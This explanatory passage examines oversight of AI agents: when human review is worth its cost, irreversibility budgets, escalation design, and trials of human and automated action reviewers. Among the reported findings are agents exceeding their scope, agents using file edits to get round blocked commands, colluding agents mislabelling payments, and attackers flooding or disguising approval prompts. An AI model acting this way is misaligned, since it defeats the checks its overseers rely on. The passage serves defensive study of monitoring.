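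Two researchers sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. The lowest class, which includes read-only tools, has 333, and the highest, for irreversible effects, has 115. Their software requests approval for tools in the top three classes, which hold 172 tools, or about a third. An unknown action counts as irreversible until someone classifies it. The labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he or she kept 75 and moved 67 to a higher class, so the true share of tools that need approval may well be larger.

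An organisation can also make actions more reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a file or record before the agent changes it. Restoring the copy may destroy work other people have done since, as Waghmare and Sufi found with whole-file copies, so the software should first check for later changes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) recommends redesigning tools or postponing their irreversible steps. The shop could suspend a suspicious account for two weeks before closing it, to give the customer time to object.

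### When review is worth its cost

Roitman's last trigger needs a number. Suppose an action is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong action causes a loss *L*. A reviewer stops a share *d* of wrong actions (the catch rate), and each review costs *c*. Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, it is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* for the errors that slip through, plus *c* for the reviewer's time. Review is cheaper when

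*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are wrong and each review costs $3, about four and a half minutes of a supervisor's time at $40 an hour. If the supervisor catches 60% of errors, review saves money on average when the possible loss exceeds $3 / (0.01 × 0.6) = $500. If the supervisor catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $2,200. The shop's $900 refund is therefore worth reviewing only in the first case. A shop can't tell which case applies unless it has measured its reviewers' catch rate.

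The formula also shows that hurrying a review can lose more money than it saves. Ninety seconds of the supervisor's time costs only $1, but if hurrying lowers the catch rate from 60% to 13.6%, reviewing an action with $1,000 at stake has an expected net gain of $0.36, compared with $3 for the slower review.

So far the reviewer makes only one kind of mistake. Reviewers also stop harmless actions, and every action has to wait. If *f* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, *B* the cost of each false block and *w* the cost of the delay, the condition becomes

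*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *w*.

Suppose the supervisor wrongly blocks 5% of harmless refunds, each false block costs $20 in lost goodwill, and the delay costs $1 per refund. Because 99 of every 100 refunds are harmless, false blocks add about $1 per refund. With the delay, the right-hand side rises from $3 to about $5. The threshold is then about $830 at a catch rate of 60% and about $3,670 at 13.6%.

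*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent that estimates its own chance of being right. The agent should escalate when that chance is below 1 − *c*/*L*. This is the simple formula with the assumption that reviewers catch every error, so it leads to too much escalation if they miss some.

The calculation changes again if the reviewer decides afresh instead of vetting the agent's proposal. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent can pass its task to a more senior one. At the last step, escalation is worthwhile only if the senior's chance of being right exceeds the junior's by more than the cost of escalating divided by the loss from a wrong decision. If the shop's agent is right 99% of the time and a tired supervisor who starts from scratch is right 97% of the time, escalation makes the average result worse even if it costs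 nothing. It can still make sense for the minority of cases in which the agent does badly.

The choice of *L* involves a value judgment. If a wrong account closure costs the shop $40 in lost sales and the customer a $600 warranty claim, review is worth its cost only if the shop counts the customer's loss. A company might not do so voluntarily, which is a good reason for laws to require human review of some decisions regardless of the company's own calculation.

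### Limits on totals

The calculation treats each action separately, and so do most permission rules. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, notes that standard policy software evaluates every request independently. An agent with permission to read confidential files and to send email could therefore read the files and then leak them by email without breaking either rule.

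A check that takes earlier steps into account can catch some of these sequences. Waghmare and Sufi applied one to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent had read any data, their rule required approval for every later action that could carry data out, including requests for web pages. It would have paused the harmful step in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule that required approval before every change would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rule produced only nine more prompts than the simpler one. But each rule produced about 1,900 prompts, or roughly three for every two runs, which would soon tire a reviewer.

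When losses can be measured, in money or other terms, a more general limit is possible, called an *irreversibility budget*. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes one for military agents. Each tool call gets a score between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent must stop for human authorisation when its total reaches the budget. In the paper's example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 but the group has a budget of 25, so the group can reach its limit while every drone is still within its own.

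*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) tested a version for companies in a simulation. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 in a day. A price alert made buying attractive to all the agents at once. Every order passed its individual check, yet the company's exposure exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. The exposure grew because 20 times as many agents shared the same limit, but a company could easily make this mistake by adding agents without changing the caps.

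The agents share one budget. Before an order goes out, software outside the agents deducts the loss likely to remain after any cancellation or refund. In the simulation, it deducted 52% of the order's value, a cautious estimate because actual losses would exceed it only 5% of the time. A $15,000 order used $7,800, so about 32 such orders would exhaust the $250,000 budget. The software refused or escalated the next one. With this budget, the company stayed within its limit in every run.

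With the budget in place, splitting an order into small pieces didn't help an attacker much. The budget stopped a $1.5 million transfer at $459,000, while checks on each piece let the full amount through. Halting all purchases once losses reached the limit worked less well than the budget, because it responded to losses that had already happened. When reports of losses arrived late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit.

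The budget also blocked useful work. It allowed only 14% of the orders prompted by the price alert, and once it ran out, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. It also depends heavily on correct charges. The company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs when charges were half the correct amount, and in 77% when colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable. The shop's agent therefore shouldn't label its own refunds as recoverable.

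### The path of an escalated action

Suppose the agent proposes a $900 refund and the shop's limit is $500. A well-designed escalation has six steps:

1. **Suspend the action.** The software holds the payment before any money moves. In the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent can meanwhile do other work or tell the customer that the refund is awaiting approval.
2. **Save its state.** The software stores the tool's name, the exact amount, the card, the order and the risk assessment, so that nothing has to be reconstructed later.
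3. **State the action and the rule it triggered.** The supervisor reads "Refund $900 on order 4471; above the $500 limit". Joshi wants the software's own reason to appear before anything the model wrote. Errico warns that attackers can make an approval prompt show one action while another runs, so the software should build the request from the saved details.
4. **Route it to someone with authority.** A clerk who may approve only $200 can't decide this case, and neither can the customer.
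5. **Set a deadline and a safe default.** The request states what happens if nobody answers in time.
6. **Resume or cancel.** If the supervisor agrees, the saved action goes ahead. If not, the agent receives the reason and can explain it to the customer.

The last step can go wrong if circumstances change during the wait, for example if a colleague has refunded the same order by phone. *Agent-First Tool API* resumes the action exactly where it was suspended, which prevents the agent from changing the amount after approval. *Right to History* (2026) repeats the permission checks on the approved action, since the agent's rights may have changed. *Faramesh* (2026) is stricter, in that a person's approval only updates the information the software uses to decide. The shop can combine these designs by freezing the refund details and repeating every check just before paying, including whether the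 order has already been refunded.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, distinguishes escalating from two other alternatives to acting: abstaining when evidence is missing, and asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. If a customer with two open orders wants to cancel "my order", the agent should ask which one, because the customer can answer faster than any supervisor. If the order database is down, neither the customer nor a supervisor can supply the missing record, so the agent should say that the lookup failed and shouldn't treat the failure as proof that the order doesn't exist.

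### A full queue and an absent approver

The path works well for a single refund, but on a busy day a supervisor who can read fifty requests carefully may receive four hundred. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this problem with 125 deliberately difficult actions by programming agents. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reached 20%. When the system escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions.

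An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a policy that escalated most routine actions, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a policy that escalated about a quarter of them, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless requests. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little. But the general result holds if extra requests make a reviewer less careful, which is plausible.

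A long queue lowers the catch rate, *d* in the review formula, so the possible loss must be larger before review is worth its cost. The shop should then escalate fewer actions, which may bring the catch rate back up. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows how to choose which cases to review when reviewers have time for only a fixed number. They should take the cases with the largest expected saving and leave any where review costs more than it saves. If they handled requests in order of arrival, a $60 refund could delay a $6,000 one.

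The shop must also decide what happens to actions that don't get a place. Letting them run defeats the purpose of the limit. Errico's specification caps the number of waiting actions. If the software refuses everything beyond the cap, an attacker who floods the queue can stop legitimate refunds but can't get a fraudulent one paid. Limiting how many requests each customer or agent can create would make flooding harder.

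If the approver is absent, a suspended action can wait forever. Joshi compared five harnesses and found that four wait without limit. A programmer who has gone to lunch can tolerate that, but a customer who needs the money for rent cannot. *Right to History* treats a request that passes its deadline as rejected, and Singapore's framework likewise recommends refusal by default. Joshi also distinguishes tasks that a person is watching from those that start on a schedule. A prompt sent to an empty office at 3 a.m. is effectively a refusal because nobody is there to approve it, so the shop should either schedule such work for the daytime or name someone on call.

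If nobody answers an agent's request for approval, the default should be the outcome that is easiest to correct later. Refusal is safe when the agent proposes to close an account, because the customer is left as she was. But if it proposes to renew a benefit that expires at midnight, refusal cuts off her income, so the default should probably be a short extension. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) allows a separate default for each question, and includes a formal handover at the end of a shift so that pending requests don't stay with someone who has gone home. A deputy can also answer requests, but only one with the same authority. The agent itself must have no means of granting the approval.

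### Should the agent's confidence count?

Low confidence is the most questionable of the three triggers. An agent that has misunderstood a request may still have high confidence in its answer, and following an instruction planted by an attacker would not necessarily lower its confidence. The errors that most need review might therefore never reach a reviewer.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close to its actual accuracy (80% versus 78%), but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These models are smaller and older than today's best, which may estimate their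 accuracy better.

When the stakes are high, even a small error in an agent's confidence estimate matters, and few estimates are accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. If a review costs $3 and catches 60% of mistakes, and a mistake could lose $500, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 99%. An agent that reports 99.5% when the correct figure is 98.5% would skip a review worth its cost. If the possible loss is $5,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

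One reply is to use the agent's uncertainty scores only to rank tasks. In *LEASH* (2026), a weak agent hands difficult computer tasks to a stronger one. The researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of test tasks, say the most uncertain 10%, would be handed over. This works as long as higher scores go with more errors, even if a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of error. It also keeps the number of escalations within the reviewers' capacity, at least while new tasks resemble the test tasks. It doesn't help with mistakes the agent is confident about, because they rank at the bottom.

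Another reply is to give the model a measured error rate and tell it how heavily mistakes are penalized. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for each type of case and stated that a wrong decision carried four times the penalty of escalating. With both figures and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7% with only the accuracy figure and minimal reasoning. A small Qwen model trained to do the calculation step by step was right almost every time, including on a type of task absent from its training. When they withheld the accuracy figure, the Qwen model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The improvement therefore depended on a measurement from outside the model, which the shop could get by rechecking a sample of past refunds of each type.

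*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing over a decision is most useful before the agent takes an irreversible action. For example, an agent that becomes unsure after sending money can only report the problem.

These replies justify using an agent's confidence to add escalations but not to remove them. If the refund agent is unsure about a $40 refund, the shop loses little by having a clerk check it. If the agent is certain about a $900 refund, the request should still go to the supervisor, because the amount alone triggers the rule and the agent may be mistakenly certain.

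## Experiments on people and automated reviewers who approve actions

The 13.6% catch rate in the review calculations above comes from an experiment on people who approve a programming agent's actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic (2026) compared these people with auto mode, the automated reviewer it wanted to replace them with.

### One dangerous command per session

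A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

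The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The other cells of this table follow from those counts:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
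| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column shows that these testers would have added little as a backup. They stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, so using both checks on every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't show how any one person's performance changed.

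The 17% rejection rate is more worrying than the 5% because it comes from people who had seen few prompts. They still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main cause. Turan's simulated reviewer, who made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, looks unrealistically accurate by comparison. Reducing the number of prompts, with no other changes, might bring an organisation's reviewers from 5% back to 17%, which is still poor.

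Unclear prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not its code. But Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, so many of the testers probably didn't read them or didn't care.

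### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it made the reviewer the default on several plans a week after publishing the result. The sample is large enough that sampling error is small (the 95% interval for the testers is roughly 12% to 16%). A larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as they would with their own data at risk. A programmer would probably look harder at a command to delete their own database, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

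The trial also covered only one kind of task. Spotting a destructive command in a coding session takes different knowledge from spotting a wrongly closed account, so a supervisor whose job is to approve closures may do better or worse.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the testers. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same catch rate without telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. A later experiment shows that a catch rate alone can mislead. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the model inside Anthropic's reviewer with a stronger one, and the reviewer's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model had refused every request to reason about an action, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set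 of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

No outside team appears to have repeated the human half of the trial. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds the trial's main conclusion believable and accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. But Willison points to the 11% of commands that the reviewer missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

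*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of programming agents, gives some support from outside the laboratory. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger is evidently not enough to make people check carefully. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but they concern the developers' own work. Anthropic's data on real sessions also favour the automated reviewer.

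### How the automated reviewer works

The reviewer is a language model. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code consults it only after applying the deny and ask rules. Claude Code also suspends very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Read-only tools run without review because they change nothing, and edits to files inside the project do too because the user can undo them. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

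The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results that tools return, which could contain planted instructions. As a result, it lacks facts it may need. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a database or made it up.

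A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The default instructions contain more than twenty block rules, which fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- trusting unknown code or services
- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work

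A clear request from the user can lift many of these blocks, but "clean up my branches" isn't supposed to count as permission to delete a batch of branches.

Some actions are meant to stay blocked whatever the user asks. Anthropic includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination among these, and organisations can add their own rules. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The block works only if a model classifies the action as forbidden, so for anything that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in the organisation's central settings.

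When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user gets approval prompts again. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the program stops instead.

Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
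| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are dangerous. At these rates, the reviewer would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. After a false block, the agent usually only has to try again. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

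In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

### Find, fix and retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for attacks that the reviewer missed. It inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, with recommendations, and kept others secret. Anthropic changed the reviewer mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

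Apollo then ran the secret attacks against the new version, which caught about half of those previously missed and missed about 2% of those previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The secret set makes this more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after test, because Anthropic couldn't simply patch each attack in it. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so it may make the new version look slightly better than it is. If the miss rate on the secret set also began at 12%, the reported changes imply a new rate just under 8%. An attacker who studies the new version could succeed more often, and these rates don't apply to everyday use, where most dangerous actions are mistakes.

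### Unstated limits and independent tests

Two outside teams got much worse results on requests that leave the limits of a task unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 such requests for software maintenance, for example to delete old files without specifying whose. They checked 253 actions that changed something, and Claude Code let through 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer because they edited files inside the project. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

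Project files are exempt on the assumption that edits to them are easy to reverse and do little harm. Ji and colleagues found that agents often used file edits to achieve what a blocked or missing command would have done. A shop that exempts "minor account edits" from review could have the same problem if changing a status field closes the account.

Yang and colleagues later tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same requests. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

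Missing information was the main cause. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had looked up. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
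|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas most adjustments to a reviewer reduce one kind and increase the other. It also changed the agents' behaviour, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 complete reruns with the limits stated. But the sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user would often forget to mention an exception.

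The remaining errors show that withholding tool results can make reviewers less accurate. In a separate comparison across several models, reviewers with clear limits but no tool results missed 60% of attempts to cancel the wrong job, because the command contained only a number. With the results, they missed 4%. In its own tests, however, Anthropic had found that adding the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer less accurate. A sensible compromise might be to have ordinary software look up the owner of job abc123 and give the reviewer only that fact.

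These studies are consistent with Anthropic's 89% figure, because its trial used commands that are dangerous in almost any context, while the other two used actions that are wrong only because of what the user meant. Automated reviewers seem to be good at judging the first kind and, without clear instructions, poor at judging the second.

### People who oversee decisions about other people

Deciding who deserves a job or a loan often takes judgment, so a reviewer of such decisions has no obviously dangerous command to look for. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination.

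The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

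Participants followed the fair and generic systems equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair system, that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice.

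So overseers can reject a lot of advice and still pass on its bias. If a system moves each choice slightly in the same direction, the totals shift even when people frequently overrule it. Singapore's framework suggests tracking the number of rejections, but that measure would have made these overseers look independent.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't inclined to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The experiment was artificial, with only a few euros at stake and applicants described by only six characteristics, but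 its participants were professionals in the relevant fields.

Experiments on public-sector decisions also suggest that automation bias is less general than usually assumed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people, including a sample of Dutch civil servants, deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. This selective trust is a problem for oversight, because an official is least likely to question the system when both make the same mistake.

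In other studies, automated advice did mislead people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, made them more racially disparate. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first but then drifted back to their old habits, so a short trial may not predict how people will use a system a year later.

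*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from recruiting, where human oversight removed much, but not all, of the bias in AI recommendations. On a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters had selected from them, the score was 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who searched without AI.

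Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks governments should stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. As a result, Green argued, requiring oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier shift blame to whoever signed the decision. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit that case to public review.

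The recruiting result shows that oversight can help, so Green's conclusion about people's abilities is probably too general. The demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency can't know whether its caseworkers resemble the recruiters or the participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment until it tests them.

### Which approvals are worth keeping

The case for removing routine prompts is strong for programming agents. People catch few dangerous commands, and the prompts annoy some users enough that they turn off every check. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval of everything contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. For users who would otherwise approve everything automatically, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate is a large improvement. Anthropic still recommended using its automated reviewer only in isolated environments when it launched the preview.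 According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the reviewer is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some human approvals. The person who made a request may know limits that they never wrote down, and Yang and colleagues' results show how important those limits are. Human reviewers also differ from one another, whereas a company that uses one automated reviewer everywhere has the same weakness everywhere, so an attacker who finds a command that passes can use it again.

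Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on, although people did badly as reviewers in its own trial. The review formula shows when the advice makes sense. Suppose again that 1% of actions are wrong and a human review costs $3. If an automated reviewer catches 89% of the wrong actions, about 0.11% of all actions are wrong and still get through. If a person catches 5% of those, as the testers did, human review is worth its cost only when a mistake would lose more than about $53,000. If a more careful person catches 60%, the threshold falls to about $4,500.

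Deleting a live customer database could easily cost more than either amount, but few routine commands would. So it makes sense to replace routine prompts with an automated reviewer and spend the time saved on a small number of serious actions. Those reviews have to differ from the prompts in the trial by showing the approver what the action will do and allowing enough time to check it. Anthropic similarly warns that its automated reviewer can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

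These results don't justify taking people out of decisions on jobs, loans or benefits. The automated reviewers were tested on programming tasks, where many harmful actions are easy to define. An automated reviewer for benefit decisions could share the biases of the system it checks, and its catch rate may not match the 89% found in those tests.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

Any organisation with an approval queue can adapt Anthropic's method. Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its supervisors catch 90% of wrong account closures. It takes past mistaken closures, changes the identifying details and places them among the supervisors' ordinary requests. The software cancels every planted closure whatever the supervisor decides. Supervisors know that the shop runs such tests but not which requests are planted.

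*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, gives credit for human oversight only after a test like this at a realistic workload. The organisation should record detection, false interventions, automation bias, workload and the speed of escalation. It must also check that the reviewer has the authority to block or reverse an action. Without that authority, the reviewer fails as a safeguard, however many errors they notice. For serious risks, the team that runs the system shouldn't be the only one to measure its reviewers. Nobody has yet tested whether organisations that follow the whole method make better decisions.

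The number of planted errors depends on how much certainty the shop wants. A supervisor who misses 10% of errors has about a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of catching 29 in a row. Catching all 29 planted errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 10%. If the supervisor misses one, the test needs 46 planted errors to support the same claim. Srivastava calculates that showing a rate below 1% takes 299 errors without a miss, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The shop should set its target before the test, or it will be tempted to accept any result.

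This test is slow at a realistic workload. If a supervisor handles forty closures in an afternoon and the shop plants errors in 1% of them, reaching 29 planted errors takes 2,900 closures, or more than 70 afternoons. Planting errors in 10% shortens the test to about seven afternoons, but supervisors who keep finding mistakes may start to read more carefully, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The shop could instead pool results from several supervisors. Anthropic's trial got a precise average this way from one command per person, but such an average can't identify a supervisor who approves everything.

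Planted errors measure only the catch rate. To measure false blocks, someone has to recheck a sample of the real requests that supervisors refused and some they approved. The shop should also run the same planted cases through any automated reviewer it is considering, because catch rates from different sets of errors aren't comparable.

The method works best when everyone agrees on the right answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. A duplicate refund is clearly wrong, but two honest recruiters may disagree about an applicant. An employer can still plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare the decisions. This can reveal that reviewers treat men and women differently, even when nobody can say which rejection was a mistake.

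## Tests for errors and security weaknesses before deployment

The review formula uses *p*, the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, which was set at 1% in the examples so far. An organisation can estimate the real share before launch by giving the agent realistic tasks and checking what it does. A lower share leaves fewer errors for human reviewers to catch, and reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in the trial with 1,053 testers.

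### What an error test checks

In a typical error test, the agent works with a copy of the organisation's records and tools while another language model plays the customer. Software then compares the agent's actions and the resulting records with what should have happened. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test set for agents that work in customer databases, includes six kinds of check, and each task uses only the relevant ones. The table shows how they apply when a customer asks a shop's agent for a $30 refund.

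| Check | What a correct run looks like |
|---|---|
| Final state | The records show one $30 refund on order 4471 |
| Expected actions | The agent looked up the order and called the refund tool |
| Details of each action | The amount and the card are right |
| Order of actions | The identity check came before the refund |
| Reply | The agent told the customer the correct amount |
| Forbidden actions | The agent never tried to open another customer's record |

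A test run fails if the agent attempts a forbidden action, even if the tool rejects it. This rule is sensible because the limit that stopped the agent in the test could be missing or misconfigured in the live system.

The same checks work for escalation. For a $900 refund, the expected action is a request to the supervisor and the forbidden action is the payment. The test also needs refunds that the agent should pay without asking, because otherwise an agent that escalates everything would get full marks. Kang and colleagues describe the same approach to refusals in tau2-bench, a set of simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, where the agent must refuse the request in some tasks and make a correct change in the others. The shop should count missed and needless escalations separately, since a missed one could lose $900 while a needless one takes a few minutes of a supervisor's time.

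The original tau-bench dates from 2024. According to *CAST* (2026), its retail part had 115 tasks in a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's 15 tools could change data. It mainly checked the final records. Its creators acknowledged that an agent could produce the correct records and still break a rule, for example by processing a return that the customer had never confirmed.

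### One bank dispute from request to score

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens across 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, health care, utilities and government benefits. In one task, a customer asks a bank to dispute a transaction she didn't authorise.

The agent starts with the customer's opening message, the bank's policy and a set of tools. It isn't told which transaction she means. The model playing the customer has the transaction details and reveals them in conversation, but it can't see the agent's tool calls. The agent looks up the account and drafts a dispute. If the draft matches those details, the simulated customer confirms it, then the surrounding software submits it. In the benchmark's standard mode, the agent has no tool for submitting anything.

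Scoring consists of an outcome check, which tests whether the records contain a dispute with the right details, and a process check, which tests whether the agent followed the rules. Ordinary software checks the order of events and the use of tools, and a language model checks the wording against a list for the task. One item on the list comes from Regulation E, the American rule on electronic payments. If a bank wants written confirmation of an error that a customer reports by phone, it must tell her so during the call and give her the address to send it to. The benchmark therefore checks that the agent gives this notice before asking her to confirm the draft.

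Two agents can file identical disputes when only one of them gives the customer notice that she has to write to the bank. Both pass the outcome check, but only the agent that gave the notice passes the process check. The omission matters because a customer who doesn't know she has to write may weaken her own claim.

Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on each task, for a total of 840 runs. The agents achieved the right outcome in 69.3% of runs but passed both the outcome and process checks in only 13.8%, so about four out of five runs with the right outcome broke at least one rule. This happened with every model, and the models ranked differently when the process was checked as well as the outcome.

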